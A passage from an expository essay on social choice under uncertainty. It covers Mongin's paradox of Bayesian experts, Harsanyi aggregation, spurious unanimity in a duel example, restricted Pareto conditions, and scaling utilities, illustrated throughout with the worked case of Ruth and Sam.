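for every state and every consequence. If there are two members and their utilities are not rescaled versions of each other, both coefficients aᵢ(p₀(s) − pᵢ(s)) must be 0. Anyone with a non-zero weight then has exactly the group's probabilities, so if the two disagree about any state, only one of them can have any weight. The group simply copies that person's ranking or, if the Pareto condition covers only indifference, possibly reverses it.

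A stronger Pareto condition requires the group to prefer one option to another if at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference. No group ranking satisfies this condition if the two members differ in both beliefs and tastes. Copying Ruth's ranking no longer works, because the group would then be indifferent whenever Ruth is, even if Sam has a preference.

With three or more members, the proof requires their tastes to differ enough that, for each member, there are two lotteries between which only that member has a preference. Mongin notes that genuine compromises are sometimes possible without this assumption.

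In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts and State-Dependent Utility Theory* (1998), Mongin shows that the problem disappears if the value of a consequence can vary with the state. Each member's ranking is then represented by a sum of numbers over states, and the group can add these numbers across members. Mongin proves that a group that respects unanimity must do this. But he is unimpressed by the solution, because the numbers combine probability with utility and are compatible with any group belief that gives positive probability to every state that matters. He thinks a theory that constrains probabilities so little is hardly Bayesian any more.

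He then determines the members' and the group's probabilities by Schmeidler, Karni and Vind's method of supposed probabilities. The group must respect the members' unanimity in their preferences under the supposed probabilities as well as in their actual preferences. The impossibility returns only for events in which the members' tastes are varied enough in every state. Within such an event, the group's probabilities must match one member's.

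Mongin illustrates the restriction with two holidaymakers. In good weather, the adventurous one prefers rock climbing to canoeing but doesn't mind whether he has a picnic or a swim, while the quiet one cares only about picnicking versus swimming. In bad weather, both are indifferent among all four activities. Their tastes are varied enough only in good weather, so the result does not restrict how the group divides its probability among different kinds of bad weather.

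### Adding weighted payoffs

Mongin's acts still assign consequences to states, but members' payoffs can be added without that assumption. Ruth and Sam can add the weighted payoffs that Skiadas's theory derives from rankings on each event. They have to mean the same acts by "the museum" and "the hike", but the museum can bring each of them something different.

| | Probability of rain | Museum's payoffs (rain, dry) | Hike's payoffs (rain, dry) | Museum's weighted payoffs | Hike's weighted payoffs |
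|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.25 | 8, 4 | 0, 8 | 2, 3 | 0, 6 |
| Sam | 0.5 | 6, 2 | 4, 6 | 3, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Sum | | | | 5, 4 | 2, 9 |

The group ranks the museum higher in the rain, by 5 to 2, and the hike higher on a dry day and overall, by 11 to 9. In general, let wᵢ be any positive weights. The group's number for act x on event F is then

V₀(x, F) = Σ wᵢVᵢ(x, F).

The group's numbers add up over disjoint events because each member's numbers do, so the group is coherent. If every member ranks x at least as high as y on F, so does the group. This holds no matter how much the members disagree about the weather or about what the acts are worth.

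The group's own probability of rain remains arbitrary. If it is 0.5, the museum is worth 10 to the group in the rain and 8 on a dry day. If it is 0.25, the museum is worth 20 and about 5.3. Whatever probability P one chooses, the group's payoff in state s is

u₀(x, s) = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ(s)/P(s))uᵢ(x, s).

Each member therefore has more influence over the group's payoffs in states they consider likely. If P is 0.375 for rain and the weights wᵢ are equal, Sam's payoffs in the rain count twice as much as Ruth's, because he thinks rain is twice as likely as she does. On a dry day, her payoffs count one and a half times as much as his.

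### One probability for the group

Ruth and Sam might want a group whose payoffs do not depend in this way on who expected what. They could require the group to have a single probability P and, on every event, a payoff that is the same weighted sum of its members' payoffs:

U₀(x, F) = Σ wᵢUᵢ(x, F).

This requirement follows from Harsanyi's theorem if the members and the group rank lotteries over act-event pairs, as in Balch's variant of Fishburn's theory, and the group respects every unanimous ranking. A single lottery can include both the museum in the rain and the hike on a dry day as prizes, so the weights must be the same for all events.

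By the averaging formula, each member's overall payoff from x gives the payoff on F the weight Pᵢ(F), while the group's gives it the weight P(F). The group's overall payoff must also equal the weighted sum of the members' overall payoffs. Subtracting one expression for it from the other leaves

Σ wᵢ(P(F) − Pᵢ(F))(Uᵢ(x, F) − Uᵢ(x, not F)) = 0

for every act x. This is Mongin's equation with the difference between an act's payoffs on two events in place of the utility of a consequence.

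With equal weights, the museum is worth 14 to the group in the rain, 6 on a dry day and 9 overall, which implies that the probability of rain is (9 − 6)/(14 − 6) = 0.375. The hike is worth 4 in the rain, 14 on a dry day and 11 overall, which implies a probability of (11 − 14)/(4 − 14) = 0.3. No single probability fits both acts, so the group fails the same test that Ruth failed when her payoffs from the matinee implied a different probability than her payoffs from the other two acts did.

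If the museum were the only act, 0.375 would be an acceptable compromise. The museum is better in the rain by 4 for both members, while the hike is worse in the rain by 8 for Ruth and by 2 for Sam. Because these pairs of differences are not proportional, the equation can hold for both acts only if w(P − 0.25) is 0 for Ruth and w(P − 0.5) is 0 for Sam. P cannot equal both 0.25 and 0.5, so one of them must have no weight. With n members, the same argument works with n acts if no member's differences are a weighted sum of the others'. All members with a non-zero weight must then have the same probability, P. The proof uses no outcomes, so leaving them out does not avoid the impossibility.

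### A duel that both men want

Gilboa and colleagues object to the Pareto condition itself, using the example of a duel. Two gentlemen agree to fight, although either could back out. Each values winning at 1, losing (and dying) at −5 and no duel at 0. Suppose each is 85 per cent sure that he will win. Fighting is then worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 to each, so both prefer the duel. The Pareto condition therefore requires the group to prefer it too, even though the two men cannot both be right about their chances.

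This kind of agreement is called spurious unanimity, a term from a paper that Mongin (2016) wrote in 1997. The men agree because their disagreements about which result is good and which is likely cancel out.

The two states are "the first man would win" and "the second man would win". In either state, the duel's weighted payoff is 0.85 for the winner and −0.75 for the loser, which sum to +0.10. A group that adds weighted payoffs therefore prefers the duel in both states, even though the unweighted payoffs sum to 1 − 5 = −4 in each. The loser's death counts for little in the group's ranking because he thought it unlikely.

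An observer who has only the men's rankings on each event cannot conclude that their agreement is spurious, because another description fits the rankings equally well.

| | Each man's probability that he would win | Payoff from winning | Payoff from losing | Weighted payoffs | Sum of the men's payoffs in each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting beliefs | 0.85 | 1 | −5 | 0.85, −0.75 | −4 |
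| Equal beliefs | 0.5 | 1.7 | −1.5 | 0.85, −0.75 | +0.2 |

Under the description with equal beliefs, the men know they are evenly matched and care about honour more than they fear death, so their agreement is genuine. No choice between fighting and staying at home, before or after any news about who is the better shot, could show which description is correct.

A lottery over act-event pairs would settle the question, provided that a duel decided by luck has the same outcomes as one decided by skill, and winning by luck is therefore worth as much to a man as winning by skill. The observer could ask each man whether he would accept a fair coin toss between winning and losing the duel. If losing is worth −5, the toss is worth −2 and he should refuse it. If the payoffs are 1.7 and −1.5, it is worth 0.1 and he should accept. The observer could run a similar test by loading only one of two pistols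 and letting the men draw lots for them.

### Unanimity about agreed chances

Gilboa and colleagues replace the Pareto condition with a restricted one. They call an act a lottery if all members agree on how likely it is to yield each outcome. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too. The duel is not a lottery, because one man gives "the first man wins" a probability of 0.85 and the other gives it 0.15. The group therefore doesn't have to follow their preference. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement is no reason for society to approve of the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

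The restricted condition provably holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probability is a weighted sum of their probabilities. The result requires each member and the group to maximise expected utility in Savage's sense, with events that they can divide as finely as they like.

The main step shows why unanimity about tastes restricts the group's beliefs. Suppose every member gives event E a probability of one half, but the group thinks E is more likely than not. Consider two acts with the same two possible outcomes, one of which the group prefers. The first act yields the preferred outcome if E occurs and the other outcome if it doesn't, and the second act does the reverse. The group prefers the first act, but every member is indifferent because both acts give an even chance of each outcome. The restricted condition rules this out, so the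 group must also give E a probability of one half. A convexity argument extends this result to all other probabilities.

This argument needs outcomes in two places. First, to tell whether an act is a lottery, we have to find the states in which it yields a given outcome and check whether the members agree on the probability of those states. Second, the two acts in the proof must yield the same two outcomes in opposite states. If acts are only names, we can't say that the museum in the rain yields the same outcome as the hike on a dry day. Rankings on separate events don't reveal the members' probabilities either, so we couldn't check whether the members agree.

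Cross-event comparisons give each member a probability and a single payoff scale for all states, so a list of everyone's payoffs could substitute for a shared outcome. For instance, the outcome of choosing the museum when it rains would be "8 for Ruth and 6 for Sam." The proof would still need acts that produce the same lists in opposite states, which is a demanding richness condition for a large group.

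Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different test. Besides unanimity, it requires some shared belief under which every member would have the preference in question. With payoffs of 1 and −5, each man needs a chance of winning above five sixths, so no shared belief would make both of them want the duel. With payoffs of 1.7 and −1.5, both would want it under any shared belief that puts each man's chance of winning between about 0.47 and 0.53. The test separates the two descriptions if one knows the payoffs. Without outcomes or cross-event comparisons, it excludes nothing, because one can always attribute the same belief to everyone and adjust their payoffs to fit.

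Even agreement on probabilities can be misleading. According to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), restricted Pareto can force a group to follow a unanimous preference that all its members would give up if they pooled their private information. Suppose four states have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Ruth has learned that the first is false, and Sam that the last is false. Each now gives the second state a probability of one half, so both reject a venture in which each would gain 2 in that state and lose 3 otherwise. If they shared what they had learned, only the two middle states would remain. The second state's probability would rise to two thirds, and the venture would have an expected value of 1/3 for each of them.

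The paper notes that one can already identify such information from the states to which each member gives probability zero. Rankings on events do not reveal even which states these are, since Ruth's indifference between all acts in the first state could mean either that she gives it probability zero or that nothing would matter to her there.

### Combining beliefs and payoffs separately

Mongin's preferred solution is to apply the Pareto condition only within each state. He imagines an insurer who consults a panel of experts about a new policy. If the insurer can find out each expert's probabilities and utilities, he can combine the probabilities by one rule and the utilities by another, and then maximise expected utility.

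Cross-event comparisons make this possible for Ruth and Sam. Averaging their probabilities gives rain a probability of 0.375. Adding their payoffs in each state then makes the museum worth 0.375 × 14 + 0.625 × 6 = 9 and the hike 0.375 × 4 + 0.625 × 14 = 10.25. The impossibility does not apply, because the group's payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs in each state but not overall. However, the group can overrule a unanimous preference, as it would in the duel, where the members' payoffs add up to −4 in both states.

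Mongin defends this by distinguishing judgements of value from judgements of fact. One might hold that people are sovereign over their own values but not over facts, and a preference between acts depends on both. He admits that the distinction does not fully support his solution either. A large fortune is worth little to someone who knows he will die tomorrow, so judgements about consequences also depend on factual beliefs. Skiadas's payoffs worsen this problem because they can include hopes and fears about what an act might have brought in other states. Ruth's disappointment with a losing ticket, for example, depends on how likely she thought it was to win.

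The method also relies on honest answers. A man who wants the duel could falsely report payoffs of 1.7 and −1.5 and an even chance of winning. Since these numbers fit all his choices between acts, the insurer's counterpart at the duel could not use those choices to show that he lied.

Another drawback of averaging probabilities is that the result can depend on whether people average before or after updating on evidence. Suppose Ruth and Sam hear a report that is three times as likely if it is going to rain as if it is not. Ruth's probability of rain rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and Sam's from 0.5 to 0.75, so their average becomes 0.625. But updating their original average of 0.375 gives about 0.643. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) avoids this conflict by combining values linearly and beliefs geometrically. With two states and equal weights, the group's odds are the geometric mean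 of the individual odds. Ruth's initial odds of 1 to 3 and Sam's of 1 to 1 give the group a probability of about 0.37 before the report and 0.63 after it, whether they combine their beliefs first or update first.

Adding weighted payoffs is also consistent with updating, but updating changes the members' influence. The evidence multiplies everyone's weighted payoffs in a state by the same factor, so adding them before the report gives the same ranking as adding them after it. If the report is right three times out of four, Ruth gave a report of rain a probability of 0.375 and Sam gave it 0.5. After they hear it, their expected payoffs count in the ratio 3 to 4, although they counted equally before. The group automatically gives more weight to the member who better predicted the report, even though the weights were supposed to concern tastes.

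### Less definite beliefs

Compromise might be easier if members were unsure of their own probabilities. Nakamura (2026) studies members who consider some probabilities more plausible than others in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* Each member i assigns every probability p a number cᵢ(p), which is 0 for the most plausible probabilities and higher for less plausible ones. The member ranks act f at least as high as act g if, for every p, the expected utility of f under p, plus cᵢ(p), is at least the expected utility of g under p. Members can therefore leave some pairs of acts unranked.

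Nakamura assumes that for each member there are two outcomes that the member ranks differently and everyone else ranks equally. If the group respects unanimity, its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities with weights αᵢ, and its number c₀(p) is at least αᵢcᵢ(p) for every member. But c₀(p) has to be 0 for some p, and that p must then be among the most plausible for everyone with a positive weight. If Ruth considers 0.25 the single most plausible probability of rain and Sam considers 0.26 the most plausible, the group has to give one of them zero weight, however similar their views are otherwise. An earlier result by Danan and colleagues left more room for compromise, since it allowed each person a set of equally acceptable probabilities and required only that the sets overlap.

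Shared beliefs are not always enough either. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, consider people who judge an act by its worst expected utility over a set of probabilities. In one of their examples, two people, say Ruth and Sam, both consider every probability possible. One outcome is worth, say, 0 to Ruth and 1 to Sam, and another is worth 1 to Ruth and 0 to Sam. An act that yields one outcome if it rains and the other if it doesn't is worth 0 to each of them, because each judges it by the worst case. A weighted sum of their values therefore makes it worth 0 to the group. But with equal weights the group values each outcome at 0.5, so if it also judges by the worst case, the act is worth 0.5. The conflict disappears only if one person has no weight. Restricting the Pareto condition to shared beliefs cannot help, because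 the two already have the same set of probabilities.

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) proves a more favourable result for people who are unsure of their tastes rather than their beliefs. It assumes that if no member ranks one lottery at least as high as another, the group doesn't either. It follows that if we pick one utility for each member from those the member considers possible, the group's set of possible utilities must include a weighted sum of the ones we picked. But the options are again lotteries with agreed chances over shared outcomes, so the theorem does not cover a disagreement between Ruth and Sam about the weather.

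The same kind of conflict can arise when objectives discount the future differently. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) uses Harsanyi's theorem to combine the objectives of an artificial agent that serves several people. In one example, an agent values play at 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work at 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.0 in total, but playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.2. The agent faces the same calculation every day, so it always plays, which is worth only 1.0, the least of the plans considered. Pitis proves that if a combined reward depends only on the current situation and action, every objective with a non-zero weight must have the group's discount factor, just as every member with a non-zero weight had to share P. One way to avoid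 this requirement is to let the reward also depend on what the agent has done before.

Pitis notes that Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities, and suggests that the artificial agent could use its own probabilities to work out what each person would ideally prefer. This makes sense if the agent is better informed than the people it serves. But the agent would need to know their payoffs separately from their beliefs, and it could not infer these from choices alone.

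### Whose preferences are stronger

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how large each member's weight should be. Doubling all of Ruth's utilities and halving her weight leaves the group's ranking unchanged. A weight of 2 for Ruth and 1 for Sam therefore shows that the group favours her only if one has already compared a unit of her utility with a unit of his. Their preferences do not supply this comparison, because each person ranks the options only for himself or herself. Sharing outcomes would not supply it either, since two people can both prefer the same concert to the same dinner without revealing who would mind missing the concert more.

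Relative utilitarianism scales each person's utility so that the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, and then adds the utilities with equal weights. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) extends this rule to people with different beliefs. The group averages the beliefs of everyone who is not indifferent between all acts, and adds their scaled utilities. Brandl derives the extended rule from six axioms, one of which treats all members symmetrically. Another adapts the restricted Pareto condition to changes in a member's preferences, so it needs outcomes for the same reason as that condition.

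The scaling itself does not require shared outcomes. With cross-event comparisons, one can scale each person's payoffs by the difference between that person's best and worst act-event pairs. Ruth's payoffs run from 0 for the hike in the rain to 8 for the museum in the rain, so one divides her payoff differences by 8. Sam's run from 2 for the museum on a dry day to 6, so one divides his by 4.

Even rankings on separate events allow a version of this if the set of acts is rich. Ruth's best possible act would be as good as the museum in the rain and the hike on a dry day, for a total weighted payoff of 2 + 6 = 8. Her worst would be as good as the hike in the rain and the museum on a dry day, for a total of 0 + 3 = 3. Her range is therefore 5, and the same calculation gives 3 for Sam. Moving the zero for rain or for dry weather changes the totals for the best and worst acts equally, so it doesn't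 affect the range. In Savage's theory, the two ways of scaling agree because some act yields the best outcome in every state and another yields the worst. For Ruth and Sam, they give slightly different weights.

Either way, the result depends on which acts are on the list. Suppose someone adds a swim in an icy lake. Sam likes it about as much as the hike, but it is worth −24 to Ruth in the rain. Ruth's payoffs now run from −24 to 8, so each difference between her other acts counts a quarter as much as before, although she feels the same about them. One of Brandl's axioms prevents such changes only if every member finds the added act exactly as good as one already on the list. Equal ranges are also a questionable measure of equal concern, since someone who cares intensely about the outing gets the same range as someone who hardly cares.

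Without shared outcomes, a group does lose Savage's way of separating its members' beliefs from their tastes. It needs that separation to average their beliefs or recognise spurious unanimity. In the duel, Savage's method would require an impossible act, one that makes the first man win in a state where he would lose. Cross-event comparisons replace Savage's convention with the members' own judgements. These comparisons can show that a man fears death five times as much as he values victory, but not whether he fears death more than his opponent does.
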